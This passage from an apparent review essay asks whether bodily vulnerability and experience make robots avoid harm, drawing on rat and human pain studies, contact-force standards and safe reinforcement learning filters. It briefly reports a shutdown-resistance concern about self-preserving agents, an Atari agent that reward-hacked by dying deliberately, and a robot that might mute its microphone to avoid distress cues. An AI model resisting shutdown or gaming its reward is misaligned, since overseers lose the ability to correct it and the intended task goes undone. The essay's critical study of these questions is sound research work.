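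In 2020 Cruz, Moita and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. A rat that freezes stops making noise, and other rats can treat the sudden silence as an alarm. They have to learn this by freezing after a shock of their own. According to IFLScience's *Rats need personal experience to recognize danger when others freeze*, rats that left the box straight after the shock, before they had time to freeze, didn't learn the signal because they hadn't linked the shock to freezing. This warning sign would be just as useful to an animal that cared only about itself.

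Freezing doesn't help the victim either. In a 1960s experiment, rats could have ended another rat's shock by pressing a bar, but they showed fear and didn't press it.

### A lever that hurts a neighbour

In the main test of *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020), a rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. One lever took about twice as much force as the other, and the researchers recorded which one each rat preferred. Over the next three days, pressing the preferred lever also gave a one-second shock to a rat in the next compartment. The rats in all but one of the groups had received shocks themselves before the test. The table shows how many rats chose their preferred lever significantly less often once it shocked the other rat.

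| Group | Rats that switched |
|---|---|
| Main group: own shocks first, victim a cage mate | 9 of 24 |
| No shocks of their own | 2 of 14 |
| Victim a stranger | 2 of 12 |
| Victim's shocks unrelated to the lever | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks to the victim | 1 of 14 |
| Harmful lever gives two pellets, other lever one | 3 of 7 |
| Harmful lever gives three pellets, other lever one | 0 of 11 |

Rats in the group with unrelated shocks witnessed similar distress but kept to their lever, so the main group was responding to having caused the shock, not just to a neighbour's distress. This fits the claim that agents learn something by acting that they don't learn by watching, though here the rats learned about harm to another animal.

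The evidence that an animal's own pain matters is weaker. The difference between nine of 24 and two of 14 could easily be due to chance. The lever choices, which carry more information than these counts, did show an effect of earlier shocks, but the gap between the two groups was clear only on the first day and no longer significant on the second and third.

The mechanism has limits that matter for anyone who wants to copy it in a robot. Some rats gave up one pellet per press to spare their neighbour, but none gave up two. As a group, another 21 rats that had practised until they firmly preferred one lever didn't switch. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues suggest that consequences for others have less influence on habitual behaviour, which could be a problem for a warehouse robot that repeats the same movements many thousands of times.

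They also injected a drug that temporarily silenced part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region with cells that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. The treated rats switched less than those injected with salt water. This result supports the idea behind Asada's proposal, that sharing another's pain can restrain an animal. It doesn't show at what stage the region matters, because the drug was active during every session.

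Nobody knows why the rats spared their neighbours. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats* that their motive could be selfish or altruistic. They may simply have disliked the squeaking. A robot with that motive could take the easier option of turning off its microphone, much as Charles at Carville disconnected his wire.

Other studies also found that rats often put themselves first. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* (2018), rats froze more at a signal that preceded their own shock than at one that preceded a companion's. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a review, describes a later version of the lever test in which one lever gave food but shocked a second rat, and the other did neither. Females tended to deliver more shocks than males, although the 2020 experiment had found no difference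 between the sexes. Monkeys may be more considerate. SHiPS Education's *The Evolution of Morality* describes an experiment in which some monkeys went hungry rather than shock another, and those that had been shocked themselves were more likely to go hungry.

### Judging a pain one has never felt

If concern for others comes from feeling pain oneself, people born unable to feel pain should have little such concern. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) by asking a dozen people with congenital insensitivity to pain, the disorder that led to Tanya's injuries, to judge the pain of others.

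The patients rated painful situations described in words much as other people did, and they recognised pain in faces about as readily. But when they watched videos of painful events in which the victim's face and voice gave no sign of pain, they gave lower and more variable ratings than other people and were less upset. The patients' ratings were closely related to how empathetic they were in general, which wasn't true of the comparison group.

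In a 2009 brain-imaging study, *Can we share a pain we never felt?*, Danziger and colleagues found that seeing other people's pain activated two of the main regions associated with shared pain, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, in these patients too. Evidently, these regions can respond to somebody else's pain even in people without a normal history of pain.

The videos are the best human evidence for premise 5. A robot often has to judge a contact before anyone cries out, and that is when the patients underestimated the pain. But the patients knew well enough which events hurt, and they must have learned most of this from what people told them and how people reacted. They were also vulnerable in every other way, so the study can't show how an invulnerable agent would judge. Danziger and colleagues measured ratings and feelings, not whether the patients hurt anyone.

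### Pain without concern

Vulnerability may help an agent recognise suffering, but it doesn't determine how the agent responds. A cat can feel pain and still play with an injured mouse, and a torturer uses what he knows from feeling pain himself to choose what to do. Of the 24 rats in Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues' main group, 15 showed no significant change, although they had all felt shocks themselves. In Yoshida and Man's equation, a negative $w$ would make the helpful Possessor gain from its Partner's hunger, without changing its body or its ability to read expressions.

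Christov-Moore and colleagues could answer that the cat doesn't depend on the mouse's future, so their argument doesn't predict that it would care. But a wolf depends on deer for food. Dependence gives an agent a reason to preserve whatever it can use, but whether that protects a particular individual depends on what the agent wants from that individual.

Vulnerability may also create new dangers. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants to persist might resist shutdown. They think that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be worse, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares some of our priorities. They test neither claim. An engineer responsible for a household robot's safety could reasonably prefer one that has no preference about being switched off.

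### A steel finger and a human one

Even a robot that cared about people would need to know what hurts them, and its own body is a poor guide. Ordinary structural steel starts to bend permanently at a stress of about 25,000 newtons per square centimetre, while ISO/TS 15066 limits steady pressure on the back of a human hand to about 200. A solid steel finger could therefore withstand a hundred times the human limit without permanent damage. Water at 60 degrees Celsius can burn skin within seconds but does not harm steel. Conversely, a splash of cold water that is harmless to a child may ruin the robot's electronics.

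Soft materials, as Man and Damasio propose, would narrow the gap between a robot's vulnerabilities and a person's. A silicone fingertip tears more easily than a steel one, and a robot that had torn one might press more gently. But silicone doesn't bruise, and a robot couldn't learn from damage to it that a person can choke or that a child's bones are still growing.

Engineers supply this knowledge as numbers. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are now part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025. A designer can convert them into speed limits with the collision formula given earlier, where $m_R$ is the robot's effective mass.

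Take an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts that carries 2 kilograms. The specification counts half of the moving parts plus the load, so $m_R$ is 12 kilograms. For the chest, it gives a limit of 280 newtons for a brief knock, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The highest permissible speed is then

$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{25{,}000}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{40}} \approx 0.58 \text{ metres per second}$$

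The table adds two cases for the hand, which has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms.

| Contact | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |

A free hand tolerates the fastest approach because it is light and the blow pushes it aside. If the hand is trapped, the safe speed falls to about a ninth. The estimate for the trapped hand is based on the lower limit for sustained contact and the assumption that the hand can't move. It is rough because the motors may keep pushing after the impact. None of these contacts would damage a steel gripper, so the robot couldn't learn the difference from harm to itself.

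The shape of the contact matters as well as the force. If the gripper presses on the back of the hand with 140 newtons through an edge of half a square centimetre, the pressure is 280 newtons per square centimetre, well above the limit of about 200. The designer has to round off the edge or keep the force below about 100 newtons.

Sami Haddadin and colleagues based their speed limits for robots on injury instead of pain. For *On making robots understand safety* (2012), they dropped weights with differently shaped tips onto pig skin at various speeds and graded the damage on a medical scale. They then drew a curve for each shape, showing how fast a given mass could move before it caused an injury they wanted to prevent.

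To use such a curve, the robot has to know how heavy its arm would feel to somebody in its way. This depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of movement, $u$:

$$m_u = \left(u^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}(q)\,u\right)^{-1}$$

where $q$ stands for the joint angles and $\Lambda$ describes the arm's inertia at the hand. An almost straight arm feels much heavier when it pushes along its own length than when it swings sideways. The controller recalculates this mass as the arm moves, looks up the curve for the part of the tool that might hit someone, and slows the arm if necessary.

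The robot can do this without feeling pain itself or caring about the person, but it needs data from a body that resembles a human one. Pig skin is a much closer match than steel. The curves cover only skin, though, so they can't show what the same blow would do to the bones in a child's hand.

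## Rare and irreversible harm: where experience teaches least

Haddadin and colleagues dropped weights on pig skin because no one is allowed to drop them on people until the skin breaks. A robot that learns from experience faces the same restriction. It can bruise tomatoes until it learns how hard to squeeze them, and a drone with a cheap plastic hull can crash thousands of times, but a household robot must not break a child's finger even once. Premise 6 is that experience still helps an agent avoid such harms, because an agent that has learned causal relationships can predict events it has never experienced. If that is wrong, experience teaches least about the harms that matter most, because the agent has no example of such a harm until it causes one.

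### What 10,000 safe contacts show

Suppose that a robot touches people 10,000 times and injures nobody. If every contact carries the same independent probability $p$ of an injury, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

This is about 3 in 10,000, which at 1,000 contacts a day would mean about one injury every three days. The true rate may be much lower, but the clean record can't show that.

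For $n$ safe contacts, the bound is roughly $3/n$. To show that the robot injures at most one person a year, its owner would need about 1.1 million contacts without an injury, which would take three years. A fleet of 1,000 robots with the same software could collect them in just over a day. But a software update may change the risk, and the calculation assumes that future contacts will resemble past ones, so thousands of safe handshakes with adults are little evidence that the robot can safely shake a toddler's hand.

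A supporter of premise 6 can reply that a robot with touch learns more from each contact than whether it caused an injury. Gentle squeezes do reveal how stiff a hand is, but as with the fruit, they don't reveal how much force would injure it. Similarly, Maass proves that safe experience can't reveal how fast the agent's own body wears.

### People who learn about risks by trying them

People also tend to misjudge rare events when they learn about them from experience. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some students read the possible outcomes of two gambles and the probability of each outcome. Others saw only two buttons, one for each gamble. Each press showed one random outcome of that gamble, and they could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

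| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading | Chose A after trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

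The choice closest to a rare accident was between losing 3 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Only 36 per cent of the readers risked the large loss, compared with 72 per cent of the students who tried the buttons. In the other problems too, these students chose as if the rare outcome mattered less to them than to the readers.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* (2006) that the students had mostly just seen too few outcomes. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. The chance of pressing the dangerous button seven times without seeing the loss is $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent. On this view, many students judged correctly from samples that happened to contain no loss.

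*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (2018), by Dirk Wulff and colleagues, covers more than 70,000 choices and largely supports Fox and Hadar. Small samples were the biggest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when the samples matched the true probabilities almost exactly. The remainder may be peculiar to human psychology, but sampling error affects robots too, because a robot that has never seen a loss has no record of one, however good its memory.

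In *The Effect of Safe Experience on a Warnings' Impact* (2008), Greg Barron, Stephen Leider and Jennifer Stack had people choose repeatedly between a safe option and one that usually paid more but occasionally caused a large loss. Those warned only after some safe experience took more risks after the warning than those warned at the start, although both groups had the same information by then.

Safe experience can be a good reason to doubt a warning that is vague or comes from an unreliable source, but it is a poor one when the harm is rare. If an action causes disaster once in a thousand tries, an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting through 50 tries without one, so 50 safe tries are almost no evidence that the warning is wrong.

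### Agents that forget the disasters they avoid

A neural network that keeps learning can forget a danger it had learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happens in a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and trains on a store of past steps. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, safe steps fill the store, and examples of the disaster become rare or disappear. The network uses the same weights for safe and dangerous states, so training on safe states can change its estimates for dangerous ones, with few or no examples left to correct them. Eventually the network rates a dangerous action highly, and the agent repeats the disaster. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalised steps leave the store too.

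Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 to the left or right each turn. The reward increases to the right, but the player falls off if it goes past either end. It can avoid falling by moving left when it is above some point and right when it is below it. The network soon learned to do this, but after further training it always moved right.

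Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found the same failure in the video game Pong, where they had forbidden the agent to enter the bottom of the screen. After training, with learning still on, the agent tried to enter it 0.012 times per game. The rate fell to 0.003 when they turned learning off, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices. Removing only the randomness didn't help, so continued learning was probably the cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move in a dangerous position fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten.

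A robot can avoid this problem if its designers freeze its network before they deploy it, but then it can't learn from later experience. Lipton and colleagues instead gave the agent a separate memory for danger. Whenever a disaster happens, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. A second network trains on equal numbers from both and learns to estimate the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will soon lead to disaster. The agent then adjusts its estimate for each action towards

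$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is the estimated future reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of what the paper calls "intrinsic fear". The danger store keeps its examples, so the agent goes on receiving the penalty long after its last disaster.

On the hill, every agent with this addition stopped falling off within 14 runs. Training more often on the recorded disasters, without the danger network, did no better than the ordinary method. When the agents had to balance a pole on a cart, the method sometimes failed because the network detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to stop the pole from falling. In the Atari game Asteroids, the agent scored more and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it also scored more but lost lives about as often as before.

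Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, the fear lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. The loss is therefore small when the best policy rarely enters the zone. This suits a car that should stay well away from pedestrians, but it suits their example of a robot barber less well, because a close shave means working near the point where the blade cuts. The method also needs disasters to fill the danger store, so it can prevent an agent from repeating a harm but not from causing it the first time.

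### Learning without causing the harm

Designers can teach an agent about a disaster in several ways without the agent ever causing one. Each method keeps part of bodily experience and replaces the rest, and none requires the agent to have anything at stake.

| Method | What remains of own action | What remains of contact sensing | Source of knowledge about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | All of it, in simulation | Whatever the simulator computes | The simulator's equations |
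| Human intervention | Everything until a person blocks an action | Everything except the harmful contact | A person who sees it coming |
| Labels on imagined behaviour | Choices tried out in a learned model | None in the experiments described here | A person who judges the imagined scenes |
| Learned safety filter | Choices tried out in a learned model | Whatever sensors the recordings include | Recordings of real failures |

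In a simulator, an agent can cause the same injury a million times. But many simulators treat objects as rigid and only approximate the forces between them, so they are least reliable about squeezing, slipping and soft tissue. For example, the collision formula in ISO/TS 15066 limits the arm described earlier to 0.58 metres per second at the chest. If a simulator made the chest half as stiff as the specification assumes, the robot would learn that 0.82 metres per second was safe. At that speed, the force on a chest of the specified stiffness would be about 396 newtons, when the limit is 280.

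Beveridge and Nayar checked a fruit simulator by squeezing real fruit, but nobody can check a simulated injury to a child by causing a real one, so the evidence has to come from crash dummies, animal tissue and accident records. People's reactions are also hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues point out that people change their strategy in response to a machine, and that safety matters most in these interactions.

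In their own method, the agent learned in the real environment while a person watched. If the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one before it took effect, and the agent received a penalty for trying. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's recorded decisions and took over. Each environment was an Atari game, and the researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe.

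Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed because the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by playing the second. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't prevent this, probably because it had been trained on few examples of that position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the new Blocker cut the death rate by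 a factor of 20.

This method also becomes slow when harm is rare. The time that a person must spend watching is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempts the Blocker needs to see. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, they would have needed to watch for about 110 days. The person must also be fast enough to intervene. A cup falls from a counter in half the time the person took over one observation in Pong.

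Robotics researchers still rely on people to prevent such harm. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in most systems that use human corrections, an operator has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's system trains a second agent to do these jobs, but a person can still take over.

A person can also judge behaviour that the robot has only simulated. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the agent learns a model of its surroundings from recorded movements and uses it to generate scenes, which a user labels as good, unsafe or neutral. It chooses scenes that it is unsure about, that differ from earlier ones, or that it predicts will be especially good or bad. Labelling the scenes it predicts will be good exposes its mistakes before it can act on them.

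Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple map with a trap in one corner. During training the agent started in the opposite corner, so agents that asked only about places they visited never learned about the trap. When they later started beside it, 75 per cent of their runs failed. The agent that asked about imagined places recognised every unsafe position and never entered the trap. However, a program answered its questions in place of a person, and in this task the agent could ask about any point on the map without working out how to get there. The result is therefore stronger evidence that asking about unvisited places helps than that the agent imagines them accurately.

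*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried the same idea with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena and 10 hours rating imagined clips from it. The agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training a standard agent, and nearly all of its unsafe events were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The agent collected two of the three apples on average.

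When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe event and trained again, the new agent was about as safe. It had learned to avoid the edge without any examples of a fall, which is strong evidence for the sceptic. The raters had marked down any clip in which the agent came close to the edge, so their knowledge of edges replaced its experience. This works when people can see the danger coming, but a rater watching a robot hold a child's hand can't see how hard it is squeezing.

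### Safety filters that predict the point of no return

Some harms become inevitable before anything visible has gone wrong. If a robot jerks up an open bag of sweets by its closed end, they will spill even if it stops immediately. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that tries to recognise such moments in advance. They didn't use a physics simulator, because they consider current ones inadequate for problems such as handling liquids. The filter works as follows:

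1. The researchers recorded 1,300 sequences of a robot arm handling a bag of Skittles. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled sweets.
2. A world model learned to compress each pair of camera images into a description $z$ and to predict the next description, $z'$, from $z$ and the robot's action.
3. People marked the images that showed spilled sweets, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learned to give these a negative score and the others a positive one.
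4. The program practised inside the world model to learn a safety value for each description, together with a backup policy that keeps this value as high as possible.
5. During use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed movement. If the safety value would be 0.3 or lower, the backup policy takes over.

The safety value in step 4 is

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

The safety value $V(z)$ is the lowest score the robot will reach if it does its best from now on. Suppose nothing has spilled yet, so the current score $\ell(z)$ is 0.8, but the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.2. Then $V(z)$ is −0.2, and the spill is already unavoidable. In a simulated task with toppling blocks, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, whereas the safety value turned negative at step 14, when they had begun to tip.

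For the test on a real robot, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a careless policy on 100 demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end. The bag had been sealed on the inside so that nothing could fall out. Like the people who received a late warning, this policy had learned from misleadingly safe experience. With an open bag, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of them. With the filter, it spilled in four of 15, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a careful policy, which did equally well with and without it.

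The improvement is probably real, but 15 runs are too few to show that a harm is rare. Even if the filter had prevented every spill, the 95 per cent upper bound on the spill rate would still have been 18 per cent.

The filter offers some support for premise 6, because it detected danger before any harm was visible and used a model that had learned what actions do. But it needed 150 real spills, and Nakamura and colleagues concede that it can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict. It still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The researchers suspect that the model recognised the new bags as similar but hadn't learned how differently they move. An agent that had learned what generally causes spills should have done better.

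The choice of sensors matters too. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72 degrees Celsius. A filter that used only an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera always succeeded. The ordinary camera's weakness was easy to miss, because a classifier using its images identified overheating correctly 87 per cent of the time. That figure was high mainly because most images were safe. When safe and overheated images counted equally, the classifier's accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

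Touch made a similar difference when the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with only a camera put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that then caused one. The model that also had a touch sensor in the finger made this mistake once. The touch sensor can detect the weight of the rice before any reaches the plate, where the camera can see it. Since both models learned from the same kind of labels, this is some of the clearest evidence for premise 3, that sensing supplies what labels leave out. Training with several sensors also improved filters that later had only a camera, though it made them more cautious.

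Later filters address other weaknesses. The one in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) corrects movements smoothly instead of switching abruptly to the backup policy. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show the robot an image of what to avoid, so that a new rule doesn't require a new filter. But as *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns, errors in the world model also distort the safety value. Its filter compares the model's predictions with what happens and assumes the worst state within the recent range of error. If the expected value is 0.5 but values in that range go as low as −0.1, the filter uses −0.1. This makes the robot more careful after surprises, but a long run without surprises could make it less careful, even though such a run provides little information about an accident that hasn't happened yet.

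*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter also can't react to a difference that the world model's compressed description leaves out. Recordings of failures help ensure that the description includes what matters. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) used about 3,000 recordings of successes and failures for one simulated task. A laboratory can't collect recordings of crushed fingers by repeatedly causing the injury, as it can with spilled sweets.

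## How reliably robots trained in different ways avoid harm

Proponents of bodily experience argue that it makes physical behaviour more reliable. Researchers can test this directly by training robots in different ways and measuring how much harm each one does. Researchers often measure only how many tasks a robot finishes, but a robot can get better at its task and still do more harm.

### Why a success rate is not a harm rate

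Reliability here means how often a robot does harm, per task or per hour, and how severe the harm is, including in conditions its training didn't cover. A robot can succeed more often and still do more harm per hour. Suppose a robot makes 10 attempts an hour at preparing coffee. In every 100 attempts, it runs out of time in 18 and spills the coffee in two, so it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. After more training, it makes 20 attempts an hour, runs out of time in eight of every 100 and still spills the coffee in two. Its success rate is now 90 per cent, but it spills coffee every two and a half hours on average instead of every five.

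Success and harm also diverged in simulations by Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*. They measured safe success, which is the share of runs in which a robot reached its goal without breaking a safety limit, and safety cost, which adds up the violations in a run. A small wheeled robot had to cross a cluttered room. When it learned from a plain signal for collisions, its safe success rate was 31 per cent and its average cost was 2.8. When it learned from a graded score for danger, safe success rose to 54 per cent, but the cost rose too, to 6.9. A safe success costs nothing, so all of the cost comes from the other runs. Their average cost was

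$$\frac{2.8}{1-0.31}\approx 4.1 \;\text{ with the plain signal,}\qquad \frac{6.9}{1-0.54}= 15 \;\text{ with the graded score.}$$

The robot with the graded score had fewer bad runs, but they were nearly four times as severe on average. Someone might accept that trade-off to get parcels delivered, but not with a toddler in the room. The two figures also don't show how many runs involved a collision, because a robot that stops halfway without touching anything also fails to achieve a safe success.

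### Practice on a robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, compared a robot that had learned from demonstrations with the same robot after it had practised. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, explain, the company first trained a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many robots, and then on demonstrations of one task. Further training went as follows:

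1. The robot attempted the task, and a person labelled each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator also took over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts.
3. A program marked an action "positive" if it improved on this prediction by enough and "negative" if it didn't. Human corrections always counted as positive.
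4. The model trained on all of the actions, with the mark as an extra input. In use, it always receives the mark "positive".

The robot could therefore learn from its bad actions instead of discarding them. On two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the version trained on demonstrations often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

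This is good evidence that a robot performs better after acting for itself. As with the second round of drone crashes, the attempts exposed the mistakes that this particular network made. However, the robot that had practised had also seen more data, and an equal number of extra demonstrations might have produced some of the gain. The company didn't test this.

The robot in the experiment took its own actions but had little other bodily experience. It had cameras and measured the positions of its joints and grippers, but it had no force readings. Its feedback on the T-shirt task was a single symbolic label per attempt.

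Amin and colleagues did not count harm separately either. An attempt failed if the robot spilled the coffee or dropped the metal filter holder, but also if it ran out of time, which caused most of the failures in another task, assembling boxes. Halving the failures therefore may not have halved the spills. The reward also penalized every step the robot took, which encouraged speed, and like the robot in the coffee example it could have done more harm per hour as it got faster. The company ran the robot for 13 hours of espresso making and had it fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs are impressive tests of endurance, but the paper does not report how often the robot damaged anything during them.

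### Training with a cost for harm

Other researchers do account for harm during training. SafeVLA (2025) uses the constrained learning that Ni and colleagues had tried on their mobile robot. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), its developers set a separate limit on each kind of safety violation and deliberately create situations that provoke unsafe behaviour.

Tayal and Nambi object that such a penalty applies everywhere, even where the robot is in no danger, so it can make the robot timid without preventing every collision. Their own method trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its present position, much like the safety value in the filter for spilled sweets. The training then minimises

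$$\mathcal{L} = \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,(1-\zeta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}$$

where $\zeta$ is 1 if the estimate is comfortably positive and 0 otherwise. In safe positions the robot learns only to do its task. In dangerous ones it learns only to get back to safety, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The finished robot runs without the extra network.

A vision-language model produced the danger score by answering questions about each camera image, such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was heading towards it. Tayal and Nambi calibrated the scores with one label per run that recorded whether anything unsafe had happened. The table gives the safe success rate and, after the semicolon, the average safety cost over 200 simulated runs. Safety costs are comparable only within a row because each task has its own safety limits.

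| Task | No safety cost | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car past obstacles | 8%; 45.7 | 22%; 2.7 | 32%; 1.3 |
| Crossing a cluttered room | 30%; 22.2 | 34%; 14.6 | 54%; 6.9 |
| Finding a place in a house | 45%; 13.2 | 59%; 1.8 | 68%; 1.4 |
| Fetching an object in a house | 15%; 14.1 | 34%; 9.0 | 49%; 5.5 |
| Reaching past a cylinder with an arm | 10%; 45.0 | 34%; 13.4 | 45%; 3.5 |

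All three versions of each robot started from the same network and had the same amount of practice acting for themselves, but they learned about harm in different ways. The version without a safety cost did far more damage in every task, so practice alone evidently doesn't teach a robot to avoid collisions if nothing marks them as bad. The other two versions learned to avoid many collisions from images and scores, without touch or a body that could break. This counts against the premise that symbolic feedback carries too little information.

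The results are more mixed on how much information the feedback needs. The plain collision signal led to considerably less safe success than the graded score in the cluttered room and in the arm's task, and slightly less in finding a place in a house. But it did better at fetching, with 60 per cent safe success against 49 for the graded score.

Even the best of these robots are far from reliable. The arm trained with ShieldVLA failed to reach its target safely in more than half of its runs. The advantage over SafeVLA may also be smaller than reported. Tayal and Nambi give the average reduction in cost as 57 per cent, but the five reductions in their table average about 47 per cent. They also trained the SafeVLA versions themselves.

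*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot inside a video world model, so nothing real breaks while it learns. The developers compared seven policies that started from the same network, trained on collision-free demonstrations. One had no further training, and another had a filter that corrected its movements during use. The other five practised tasks for reward, in a simulator or a world model, and only SafeVLA and SafeDojo added a safety penalty. SafeDojo also needed examples of harm. For each group of tasks, its developers used 1,500 simulated recordings, half of them with collisions, to train the world model and a network that estimates the chance of contact at each step.

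SafeDojo counts any contact with an obstacle as harm, whether the arm brushes it or knocks it over. Each run's risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit is 0.2. A run with three steps of certain contact and no risk in the other steps would score $3/16$, or about 0.19, which is within the limit. The safe success rate is stricter because it excludes any run with a collision.

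### Results outside the training setting

When obstacles were close to the object the arm had to handle, as in training, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 8.25 percentage points higher than its best rival's. The developers then tested an arrangement the arm hadn't practised, with obstacles further from the object but in the arm's path. They claim only that SafeDojo was competitive there with the best rival trained without a world model.

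The method carried over to a real arm, where it had the best average results across five tasks. The developers adapted it with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, and every collision it had learned from was simulated. A robot can therefore learn something useful about real collisions without experiencing any, although five tasks are too few to show how widely this holds.

Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting of their simulated rooms after training. In the cluttered room, SafeVLA's safe success rate fell only from 34 to 30 per cent, but its safety cost rose by 55 per cent, from 14.6 to 22.7, so the success rate alone did not show most of the deterioration. Tayal and Nambi emphasise that their own method performed better under these changes. Its cost fell when the robot had to find a place in the house, but rose from 5.5 to as much as 7.2 when the robot had to fetch an object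 there. In the cluttered room, changing both colours and lighting raised its cost from 6.9 to 10.7, the same proportional increase as SafeVLA's, though the cost was still less than half of SafeVLA's.

These are mild tests of unfamiliar conditions, since changing a cup's colour does not change the force needed to break it. Changes in weight, stiffness and friction matter most for contact.

### Where capable agents still fail in contact

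General-purpose AI models know far more physics than these robots, but handling objects remains their main weakness. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven leading models on 35 experiments in a simulated laboratory, such as measuring the focal length of a lens or the concentration of an acid. Each model had a goal but no instructions, and wrote programs to operate a robot arm and read the instruments through cameras. The quantity it had to measure changed from run to run. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most tasks, at 41.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra completed 35.7 per cent, and four of the seven models completed less than 9 per cent.

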